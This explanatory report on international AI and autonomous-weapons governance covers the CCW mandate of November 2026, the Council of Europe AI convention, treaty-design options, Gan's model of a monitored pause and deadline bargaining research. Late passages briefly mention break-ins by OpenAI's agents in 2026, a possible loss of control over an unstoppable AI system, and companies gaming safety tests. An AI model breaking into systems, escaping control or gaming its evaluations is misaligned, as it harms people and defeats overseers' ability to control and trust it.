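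Governments can block decisions on procedure as well as substance. In November 2023, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure, and the dispute took up more than a day of a three-day meeting, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). The delegates then worked informally, which shut out observers and campaigners. Two years later, Australia (2025) protested on behalf of 49 other governments against further attempts to keep observers from taking part fully. That year's annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, a bulletin from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Delegates set the dates of the next sessions and skipped the general debate.

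### From a draft text to a set of elements

The 2023 mandate was the first to run for three years. The expert group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, used the time to write a "rolling text", a draft he revised after each round of comments. In September 2025, 42 governments declared they were ready to negotiate a treaty based on this text. Two months later, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a paper to the annual meeting on behalf of 44 governments, including France, Germany and Pakistan.

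The chair had to keep the text narrow to get it through. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, he urged delegations in early 2026 not to introduce new ideas. Some participants complained that the text left out language they had already agreed to on predictability, traceability and reliability. When he opened the last session under the mandate, on 31 August, he reminded the group of its exact task and added, "Nothing less, but also nothing more" (UN transcript, 2026). The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

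The report describes an autonomous weapon as a system that can identify, select and attack targets without its operator intervening. A weapon doesn't fit this description if a person chooses the specific target and when to attack it. People are always responsible for an attack. States should keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit where, for how long and against what kinds of target they operate, and be able to switch them off where feasible. States should also guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too much.

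According to 日本時事新聞, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, was dissatisfied that the group had mostly confirmed general principles of existing law and had failed to agree on specific bans or restrictions. A ban on weapons with unpredictable effects had broad support, but the final text did not include it. This is the difference between 6 and 2 in the example of the five governments.

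### The compromise of 21 November 2026

In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC called on governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The deadline had no consequences for governments that missed it. The CCW's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 November 2026, was the last real opportunity to start negotiations before that date.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to negotiate a new protocol. They argued that negotiators should settle the remaining disagreements during the negotiation and not go through another round of discussion first. The United States wanted a non-binding text, which governments could update as the technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It added that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions, properly used,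 could reduce the danger to civilians. 日本時事新聞 compares the proposals with the result:

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Due | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven countries | A protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | A protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
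| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Halfway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The United States, Russia and Israel reportedly opposed this approach (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). The conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" and participants had settled on "develop" instead (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

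The conference ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Under the new mandate, the experts will examine how existing law applies to autonomous weapons and whether it needs further development. They will also recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The members agreed on the mandate without adopting an agenda or rules of procedure, and disputes over procedure prevented them from formally reviewing the convention. The final document does not name the states that objected.

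### Progress or delay?

*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The Swiss government saw a "significant step forward", in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). They have a point, because the experts must now write an instrument instead of just a list of elements, have two years instead of three, and must address the question of a protocol. The United States did not get the non-binding text or the five years it had asked for.

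The opposing argument is that the experts still have only ten days a year and still need consensus, so any government that opposes a protocol can block the recommendation in 2028. Brazil's ambassador, Federico Meyer, complained that the technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Yeni Şafak quotes Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, as calling the mandate "watered-down".

Critics said much the same in 2023, when Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* argued that the wording of that year's mandate was meant to give "an illusion of moving closer to negotiations". The next three years partly contradict this, because the experts delivered the elements and the members made them the basis of the next step. But the critics were right about the main dispute, the instrument's legal force, on which the talks have stalled. The 2023 mandate told the experts to work "without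 prejudging" the nature of the instrument, and the 2026 mandate leaves it just as open.

This may be all that consensus allows for now. If the United States, Russia and Israel prefer no protocol to any protocol, two more years of drafting will not produce a binding text that everyone accepts. The compromise spared them from having to state that preference. It also makes leaving harder for supporters of a treaty, because they would be abandoning a forum that has just promised them an instrument.

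### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe dealt with a similar dispute differently in its convention on AI and human rights, which negotiators finished in March 2024. All 46 member states took part in the talks, along with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. The United States wanted the treaty to cover public authorities and to leave companies out unless a government opted in. The European Commission wanted companies covered as well. The convention is binding, but it lets each party choose how to apply it to private companies.

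Article 3 of the convention contains the compromise. Every party must apply the treaty's obligations to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" and file a declaration saying whether it will apply the treaty's obligations to them directly or take "other appropriate measures". A party can't ignore private companies, but it can argue that its existing laws are enough. The treaty also exempts national defence and lets parties leave out activities that protect national security.

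The United States was an observer with no vote in the drafting committee, but it won much of what it wanted because the other participants wanted its signature. It signed on the day the treaty opened for signature in September 2024, as did the United Kingdom, the EU and Israel.

Negotiators in the weapons talks agreed on much of the content but postponed deciding whether it would be legally binding. The European negotiators finished a treaty in about two years by making it binding while letting the content vary between parties. As a result, two parties can both comply while one regulates AI companies closely and the other barely at all. This is a serious gap for frontier AI because companies develop the most capable models.

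The convention takes effect only once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. By September 2025, a year after it opened for signature, fewer than five had ratified it. The Council's treaty office publishes the current count. American ratification looks unlikely under Trump.

### Taking the text to the General Assembly

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons can't switch to voting without consensus. But supporters of a treaty can take their text to a forum that does vote. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, at a UN conference. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. The treaty took effect at the end of 2014. Russia never joined, and the United States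 signed but did not ratify it.

This worked because the negotiators had already finished the text and only three governments objected. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons have the votes, with 163 in favor of October's resolution, but they have no treaty text to vote on. The resolution only called on the CCW's members to negotiate, and three weeks later those members declined. The Assembly could also start its own negotiations, and A News notes that Stop Killer Robots had named it as a possible forum before the conference.

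Moving a treaty to another forum doesn't always remove the veto. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty at the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. Australia then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it, including the United States, China, India and North Korea, so any one of them can still block it. Thirty years later it is still not in force. The Council of Europe avoided this problem with its AI treaty by requiring only five ratifications and not requiring any particular country to ratify.

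### Treaties among willing states

Governments can also leave the forum and write a treaty with whoever wants one. In 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened their rules on landmines but would not ban anti-personnel mines. That October Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban on these mines. They wrote the text in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, and 122 states signed it in December 1997.

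The negotiations over cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, are even closer to the present case. At the CCW's review conference in November 2006, Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden proposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules but failed to get it (their paper is reprinted in Human Rights Watch's *Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-Binding Instrument*). Norway announced on the last day that it would start separate talks, and 18 months later 107 states took part in the Dublin conference that adopted a ban. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Final Document* (2008) does not list China, India or Israel among the participants, and the United States and Russia did not take part either. By 2026 the treaty had 112 parties, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review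 Conference* (2026).

Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand were among the proposing countries in both 2006 and 2026, so they know this option. In 2006 they could point to a clear failure, but the current mandate runs until 2028, and many of the 98 states that support a treaty may prefer to wait for its result.

### What is lost when the main powers stay out

In the five-government example, A accepts a strictness of 2, and the other four could agree on 6 without it. Suppose A owns half of all the weapons. A treaty among the other four would apply a strictness of 6 to half the weapons, for an average of 3 across all weapons, which is better than the 2 that consensus would give. If A owns 80%, the average falls to 1.2, and the weaker rule that includes everyone is better. The two options are equal when A owns two thirds.

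The calculation assumes that the four would accept a limit of 6 even though A accepts no limit, which is doubtful for weapons they might face in a war. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they would leave the landmine treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. Lithuania also left the treaty on cluster munitions.

The calculation leaves out the influence a treaty can have on countries that don't join it. The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, Textron, stopped making them in 2016, after sales fell and campaigners put pressure on investors. But the effect was limited. In 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions from its stocks to Ukraine, where Russia was already using its own.

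A treaty among willing states would miss a very large share of frontier AI development, since most of the companies that develop the most capable models are in the United States and China. Such a treaty would have one advantage over a ban on weapons, because its members could require tests of every model sold in their own markets, including American and Chinese ones, much as the EU does under its AI Act. The tests would not cover models that a company uses only internally or supplies only to its own country's armed forces.

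## How long can AI talks wait?

The experts on autonomous weapons have until 2028 to propose an instrument. Landmines changed little while governments negotiated over them, but AI can change a lot in two years. A draft limit can become obsolete, the leading country can lose its lead, and each side can have less time to respond if the other cheats.

### What changes during the talks

Limits on computing power go out of date especially quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times the upper limit to train, so the treaty would ban training it again. But developers keep finding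 ways to get the same result from less computing. If they halved the requirement every year (an invented rate), a company could train an equally capable model within the limit after two years of talks. The negotiators would then have to lower the limit or accept a weaker treaty than they had drafted.

Lost time on verification is harder to make up. Inspectors can follow frontier training because it needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from only a few suppliers. Scher and colleagues argue that the longer governments wait, the more likely chips are to spread and supply bottlenecks are to loosen. Their proposed treaty would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so if thousands of small owners bought them before the treaty took effect, inspectors would have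 to find them all.

Delay can also help. Engineers could use the time to develop tamper-resistant monitoring devices, and governments may agree more about the risks as they see more of them.

A government's willingness to wait also depends on how it expects the balance between the countries to change. A government that expects to catch up would rather negotiate later, from a stronger position. The leading government would rather settle now, unless it expects its lead to grow. If both governments expect their positions to improve, both will wait.

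### A pause between two countries

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) calculates how long two rival countries could keep up a pause in AI development. In the model, the follower is six months behind the leader. Both agree to stop making their models more capable for 36 months while they continue safety research, but either could secretly resume. The response window is how long the other country has to discover this and still have time to restart its own programme before it loses its position. If the follower cheats, the window is the time it needs to catch up with the leader's frozen models, minus the time the leader needs to restart. Gan sets the restart time to zero in the main example.

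The follower progresses through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. This is why a follower six months behind needs about 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If the follower's own research has a constant speed, the catch-up time is ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*, where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The 12-month figure uses *u* = 4 and *δ* = 0.133.

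The follower's own research speeds up, however, because the pause does not stop companies from adding computing power. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. A follower that cheats in month 12 starts from the same gap as one that cheats on the first day, but with twice the research capacity, so it catches up in 8.61 months. One that cheats in month 24 has four times the capacity and needs only 5.74 months. The leader's visible lead is the same in month 24 as on the first day, but the leader has less than half as much time to respond.

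### When monitoring costs more than the pause is worth

Gan gives each country 2.5 points if both pause and 1 point if both race. If one country cheats and its rival doesn't respond in time, the cheater gets 3.2 points and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival discovers the cheating in time, it starts racing again, because 1 point is better than 0.6, and both countries end up with 1.

Suppose inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month. The probability that they miss it throughout a window of *w* months is then e^(−*mw*), so cheating brings an average of 1 + 2.2e^(−*mw*) points, compared with 2.5 for complying. Cheating stops being the better choice once the probability of discovery reaches 32%, which requires *m* = 0.383/*w*. For a 12-month window, that is a rate of 0.032 a month, or one discovery in about 31 months.

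Monitoring at a rate of *m* a month takes 27*m* points from each country. Since a country gains 1.5 points if both pause instead of racing, it will accept a rate of at most 1.5/27, or 0.056 a month. That rate deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months, and the follower's window shrinks to this length in month 18.9. Until then cooperation is "supportable", meaning that the countries can deter each other with a level of monitoring both will accept. In month 24, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would take 1.8 points from each country, more than it gains from the pause.

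Even while cooperation is supportable, each country may still race because it expects the other to. The last supportable month also depends heavily on the inputs:

| Version of the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Verified matched safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 31.8, after which the model no longer applies |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | Never |
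| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Under matched safety research, the follower does as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check that it does. In Gan's simulation, this reduces the risk of a catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by 32%. Gan applies the same reduction to the main example, lowering the assumed risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. Pausing is then worth 2.6 points instead of 2.5, so cheating is less tempting and each country will pay more for monitoring. The shortest workable window falls to 5.44 months. The benefit disappears if the extra inspections raise the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

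If monitoring costs half as much, a window of 3.45 months is enough. In this version, cooperation doesn't break down in month 31.8, because only 4.2 months of the pause remain by then. The leader will restart on schedule before a follower that cheats can catch up, so the model no longer describes the choice.

### How much weight the dates can bear

None of these dates is a forecast. Gan chose the points and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and writes that there is no evidence to guide estimates of how much countries value survival and strategic control. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If this window shrinks as computing power grows, cooperation may be supportable only until month 12.4.

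Changing the assumed risk moves the dates even more. The main example assumes a 40% risk of catastrophe if both countries race, but the risk is 80% in Gan's simulation of a race. At 80%, a country would at first rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible, and cooperation is supportable only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the pause is worth so little that cooperation is supportable only until month 0.1. The direction of the effect is more reliable than any of the dates. If models stand still while the follower's research capacity grows, a secret programme will take less time to catch up the later it starts.

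Deterrence is also a low standard, because 68% of attempts to cheat would still succeed with just enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable. A government that wanted to catch 90% of attempts would need an initial discovery rate of 0.19 a month, which would cost 5.2 points, more than three times what the pause is worth. Gan's estimate includes the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it may reveal, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

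The model also counts months from the start of a pause, but the governments in today's talks have not agreed to one. In Gan's simulation of an unrestrained race, the catch-up time starts at 12 months and never falls below 9.9. On these assumptions, a month of talks before a pause shortens the response window less than a month of the pause itself. The greater risk of delay comes from the race. Gan assumes that a full-speed race takes 18 months and that three quarters of its danger falls in the last three, which makes those months on average 15 times as dangerous as the earlier ones. A few weeks of delay near the end could therefore be as dangerous as a year of delay early on, and negotiators may not know which stage they have reached.

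### Review dates, expiry clauses and exit

Inspections that deter cheating at the start of a pause may not do so a year later. Suppose a treaty fixes monitoring at the lowest rate that deters cheating on the first day of Gan's example. By month 12, inspectors have only a 24% chance of discovering a secret programme in time, and cheating brings an average of 2.67 points, compared with 2.5 for complying. The parties could write a rising monitoring standard into the treaty or set dates to review and adjust the standard.

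At a review date, the parties re-examine the terms while the agreement stays in force. An expiry clause ends the agreement on a fixed date unless the parties extend it, and a withdrawal clause lets one party leave after giving notice. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) also considers relaxation conditions, which allow developers to use more computing power once AI has become safer in some agreed way. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey sets conditions for ending its limits once they have served their purpose. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

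Good conditions for relaxing limits on AI are hard to write. A council of experts could judge whether developers know how to control advanced systems, but governments may disagree with its judgment. Another condition could be that paid testers fail to get harmful answers out of a capable model, but companies would work to pass the test whether or not that made AI safer. A third could be a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose, and a good record with restricted models is weak evidence that more powerful ones are safe. A fixed end date avoids these disputes, but the limits would end whether or not AI had become safe.

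Finke therefore proposes postponing the question. The parties would limit computing power for training for five years and set up an organisation to work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties can't agree on the conditions by the end of that period, they may extend the agreement for two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a party may leave with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a large AI data centre. The notice period should give the others time to react if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up.

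These clauses make a first agreement easier to sign because governments don't have to settle what counts as safe first, and they can get out later if they change their minds about the risks. The ozone treaties are a partial precedent. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments committed mainly to research, and they agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke puts limits first because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

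If Fearon is right, shorter agreements should also take less time to negotiate. In the earlier example of two rival standards, the expected delay for a five-year agreement would be only five months. Short pauses are easier to protect against cheating. Under Gan's assumptions, a follower that cheated during a one-year pause would not overtake the leader before the pause was due to end.

### The risk at renewal

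The time saved at the first signing may be lost later. If the two governments fight the same contest over each renewal, four five-year terms bring a total expected delay of 20 months, three quarters of it at the renewals. A single twenty-year agreement has the same expected delay. If the old terms lapse during the renewal talks, there is no standard, but if they stay in force, the government that prefers them has no reason to hurry.

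Under Finke's proposal the limits end if the parties can't agree to extend them, so a government that wants them gone only has to refuse. If the limits instead continued until everyone agreed to relax them, the most cautious government could keep them forever. So negotiators who disagree about the risks may argue as hard over the default as they would have over a permanent treaty. One way to weaken both vetoes, which Finke mentions, is to let a specified group of members decide on the next phase.

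Finke also warns that developers who expect no renewal could spend the last months preparing to expand, and that lobbyists would concentrate on the renewal date. The jump when the limit ends could be very large. If computing power doubled every six months for five years, it would grow about a thousandfold. Growth that fast would be hard to sustain for so long, but even a much smaller increase could make an abrupt end dangerous. Finke would rather raise the limit in steps.

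Nuclear treaties with fixed terms have been made permanent in some cases and expired in others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term that could be extended by up to five years. The two governments agreed to extend it shortly before it would have lapsed, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has since expired.

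Withdrawal clauses cause disputes of their own, because each government decides for itself which events are extraordinary enough to justify leaving. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under such a clause. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other members still dispute whether the withdrawal was valid. Finke would leave the clause out if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

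### Preparing a text before a crisis

All of this assumes that governments are willing to sign something. Wilkinson and colleagues, who expect serious limits on frontier AI only after a crisis, recommend writing "off-the-shelf" treaties now, since ministers won't have time to draft them from scratch in an emergency. Each treaty would set out the scope and main obligations, with optional parts that let governments adapt the text to the event, such as an attack with an AI-designed pathogen or a failure of the financial system. Existing institutions would monitor compliance. Governments could also agree beforehand on "red lines" that would trigger emergency measures. Some organisations, such as the Financial Stability Board, could prepare their own procedures without waiting for a treaty.

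The paper's example of a prepared text is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigeration. The United States had led work on a full draft years earlier, so governments could act fairly quickly once they were ready to agree. No sudden disaster preceded Kigali, so it supports preparing drafts but not the claim that agreement needs a crisis. Nuclear safety is a better example of both parts of the argument. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and they could build on guidelines the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published.

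Wilkinson and colleagues also compare three other crises. After the financial crisis of 2008, governments tightened banking rules considerably. The crisis had hit all major economies at once, experts broadly understood how it had spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It led to reforms in Britain but to few new international arrangements, because no international body was responsible. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments argued about the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines, and the agreement they later adopted left important commitments non-binding. Three cases that Wilkinson and colleagues chose themselves can't show how often crises lead to agreement, but they suggest why preparation helps.

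A weakness of Wilkinson and colleagues' proposal is that governments would have to agree in advance on the main obligations and, in general terms, on enforcement, which is where today's talks are stuck. The hardest questions about enforcement and sovereignty would wait until governments formally approve the text, so much of the bargaining would still take place during the emergency. But a draft can be useful without every government's consent, and Scher and colleagues have already written a complete example treaty with a commentary. The numbers in such a draft will go out of date, so they should be in an annex that a technical body can update.

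### The danger of waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach "explicitly second-best" and do not suggest that governments should wait for a disaster. A government could still draw that conclusion from their argument. Waiting would be a large gamble, because the crisis would have to be bad enough to change the minds of the most reluctant governments but mild enough to leave time for a response. Scher and colleagues fear that the first event that is large enough could be the loss of control over a system that humans cannot stop, after which no treaty would help.

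A crisis that the world survives might still not produce an agreement. The COVID-19 pandemic killed more than 7 million people by the official count, and it divided governments. An AI disaster could do the same if one country's model harmed another country, since the victim might suspect an attack. Political attention also fades, and a government that agreed to inspections in the first weeks might refuse them a year later. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 were far smaller, and the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on that September doesn't limit either country's AI development.

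On balance, the evidence favours drafting texts now while continuing to negotiate whatever governments will already accept. A joint exercise in counting chips or checking test records would be useful even if no crisis came. If one did, inspectors would have methods that both sides had tried, and monitoring might cost less. In Gan's model, the cost of monitoring has a large effect on how long a pause can last. The drafts should also include rules for lifting emergency limits, because frightened governments may accept strict limits quickly without agreeing how to end them.

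## Do deadlines produce agreement?

Negotiators who fear the effects of delay often propose a deadline for agreement. The United States and China promised an exchange on AI by November 2026, and the UN Secretary-General wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of that year. The effect of a deadline depends on what happens to the parties if they miss it.

### Soft and hard deadlines

A soft deadline is a target date, and talks can go on much as before if it is missed. When a hard deadline passes, the parties lose the chance to agree or face different consequences for not agreeing. The target for autonomous weapons was soft, since governments that missed it could keep meeting in Geneva under a new mandate. The US-China trade truce has a harder deadline, because either government could raise tariffs again once the truce expires. That puts pressure on the trade negotiators but not on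 the AI dialogue, unless one government makes progress on AI a condition of extending the truce.

A deadline can put more pressure on one party than on the other. In 2016 the EU refused to discuss Britain's departure until Britain gave formal notice, which would start a two-year deadline. *Tik tok tactics*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade, describes how this strengthened the EU's position. Running out of time without a deal would have hurt both sides, but Britain had a much larger share of its trade at stake. The two sides still extended the deadline three times, and Britain left ten months after the original date.

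### A contest on the last day

The two governments with rival testing standards in the earlier example had no deadline. Suppose they now face a hard one. On the last day, each must decide whether to concede or hold without knowing what the other will do. If only one concedes, it gets 4 points and the other gets 6, as before. If both concede, they compromise and get 5 each. If neither concedes, the talks collapse and both get 0.

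If the rival concedes with probability *p*, conceding brings an average of 5*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + *p* points, and holding brings 6*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.8, so in the mixed equilibrium each government has an 80% chance of conceding. The talks collapse when both hold, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the unequal payoffs are 3 and 7 instead of 4 and 6, conceding brings 3 + 2*p* and holding brings 7*p*, so each government has only a 60% chance of conceding and the risk of collapse rises to 16%.

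The result also depends on what the governments get if they miss the date. With payoffs of 4 and 6, and a no-deal outcome of *x* points for each government, each concedes with a probability of (4 − *x*)/(5 − *x*):

| No-deal outcome for each side | Chance that each concedes | Chance that neither does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 4% |
| 2 | 67% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% |

The last row describes a soft deadline, where missing the date only returns the two governments to the contest without a deadline. Each can expect an average of 4 points from that contest, after subtracting the losses from waiting, so neither has a particular reason to concede on the day.

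A hard deadline can also stall the talks until it arrives. Each government expects 4.8 points on the last day and loses 0.1 points for each month of waiting. If the deadline is less than eight months away, each government expects more from waiting than the 4 points it would get by conceding now, so neither concedes. Observers could easily mistake this for a collapse of the talks.

With a deadline three months away, each government can still expect to do better than in the open-ended contest, averaging 4.5 points instead of 4. The deadline may not be better for people who would be safer under either version of the standard. Without a deadline they eventually get a standard, after ten months on average, while with one they get it sooner but have a 4% chance of never getting it.

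If the deadline hurts only one side, it mainly changes who wins. Suppose government B would get 4.5 points without a deal, perhaps because it already has a good arrangement with its own companies, while A would get nothing. B then does better by holding firm, whatever A does. Once A realises this, it accepts B's version, because 4 points is better than 0.

Like the contest without a deadline, this one also has equilibria in which both governments expect the same one to concede, and in those the talks never collapse. The 4% is therefore an example of the risk of collapse when neither government knows which one will concede.

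### What happened in the laboratory

In four experiments, Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker tested how people behave near a hard deadline (*The Deadline Effect in Bargaining*, 1988). Anonymous pairs used computer terminals to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize, and the two bargainers' prizes often differed in value. When they did, two splits looked fair, one with equal numbers of tickets and one with equal expected winnings. Pairs had 9 to 12 minutes to agree and got nothing if they didn't.

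About 41% of the agreements in the bargaining experiments came in the last 30 seconds, which made up 4% to 6% of the available time. Slightly more than half of these came in the last five seconds. Changing the prizes or what the bargainers knew about them affected the terms of the agreements much more than their timing.

Late agreements are also common outside the laboratory. In a sample of court cases that the legal scholar Gerald Williams described in 1983, 70% settled in the last 30 days before the trial and 13% on the day of the trial. A trial is a fairly firm deadline because a judge or jury then decides the case instead of the parties.

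These figures show when people agree, but not whether a deadline makes agreement more likely, since some of the pairs might have agreed anyway. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), which pools earlier experiments, provides more direct evidence. High time pressure made concessions and agreements more likely than low time pressure did. The effect on how people negotiated was stronger near the deadline and in simple negotiations, and weaker against an inflexible opponent.

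A later experiment at Bilkent University in Turkey found instead that shorter deadlines led to fewer agreements. In it, 360 students negotiated in pairs over how to divide a salary budget, after a quiz had ranked one member of each pair above the other. The instructions said that the better performer had received two thirds in the past, so either that split or an equal one could seem fair. The share of pairs that failed to agree was 4.5% with ten minutes to negotiate, 31.4% with 90 seconds and 38.1% with 45 seconds. First offers and concessions were much the same under the ten-minute and 90-second limits, and even pairs with 45 seconds had time for several offers. Time pressure reduced agreement most when the first offers were far apart.

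The Bilkent students were more like governments with rival standards than most of the earlier bargainers were, because each side had a principle to defend. Their results fit the example, in which a larger gap between winning and losing makes collapse more likely. But their time limits were extremely short, and none of them had to report to a parliament or an industry. It isn't clear whether a treaty conference with two weeks left is more like the 90-second version or the ten-minute one.

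### Why negotiators fear deadlines

Many negotiators dislike deadlines, even though deadlines may help them. Don Moore, a psychologist then at Carnegie Mellon University, asked people to predict how a deadline would affect a negotiation. *Famous Negotiations Cases*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, reports that even experienced negotiators expected a shared deadline to hurt them by forcing them to concede early. They overlooked that the other side faced the same deadline.

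The mistake leads people to hide their deadlines, as Moore (2004) found in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines*. In these experiments, buyers and sellers negotiated while one of them had a final deadline, which the other did not always know about. People expected to do worse if they revealed the deadline, but they did better. A seller who secretly has to finish in ten minutes concedes quickly, while a buyer who expects an hour of talks starts slowly. If the buyer knows about the deadline, both have to hurry.

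Another experiment, *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes*, reported the same benefit even for negotiators who had poor alternatives to a deal. This result needs more caution than those from Moore's own 2004 experiments. Moore and Francesca Gino published a closely related paper in 2008, and Moore has since stated that Gino collected and analysed its data. Harvard found Gino responsible for research misconduct in other studies, which she denies.

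Esade distinguishes a final deadline from a time cost, a loss that grows with every day of talks. A negotiator with higher time costs than the other side should hide them, because an opponent who can wait longer will use delay to win concessions. Parties to international talks often face both. For example, a government may announce that its mandate ends in December while concealing how badly it needs a deal before an election.

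According to the Program on Negotiation's *Get Time on Your Side*, Moore's research also found that even an arbitrary final deadline curbs stalling. But an experimenter enforces the deadline by ending the session, while governments that set an arbitrary deadline can postpone it.

Unpredictable deadlines may encourage earlier agreement than known ones. In theory, people wait for a known deadline partly because each expects to be in the stronger position at the end. If the talks could end at any moment, they can't plan to use that strength on the last day. A serious AI accident would be a deadline of this kind, but it can create urgency only among governments that already believe one could happen.

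### The EU's legal date of 2 August 2026

The EU set itself a harder deadline in the AI Act, which took effect in August 2024. Its rules for high-risk systems used in areas such as hiring, credit checks, education and border control were to apply from 2 August 2026, whether or not anyone was ready.

The technical standards were not ready. In 2023 the European Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on risk management, data quality, human oversight and other parts of the Act, originally due in April 2025. A company that follows a standard the Commission has approved can presume that it complies with the corresponding legal requirement. Without one, it has to work out for itself what the requirement means and how to prove compliance. The experts were working by consensus on subjects with little established practice, and they missed the deadline. In October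 2025 CEN and CENELEC changed their procedures to speed up the work, but they still aimed to have the main standards ready only around the end of 2026.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would postpone the high-risk rules and amend other parts of the Act. Under the proposal, the rules would start some months after the Commission had confirmed that the standards were available, or on a fixed date at the latest. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates only. Fixed dates would let companies plan and prevent anyone from delaying the law by delaying the standards, but the standards could be late again.

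### The failed session of 28 April

The two institutions held their first trilogue, a closed negotiation that also includes the Commission, on 26 March 2026. By mid-April they had settled most of the text, including the new dates. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a restricted note to member governments, lists five topics that were still open. The hardest concerned AI in products already covered by other safety laws, such as medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery.

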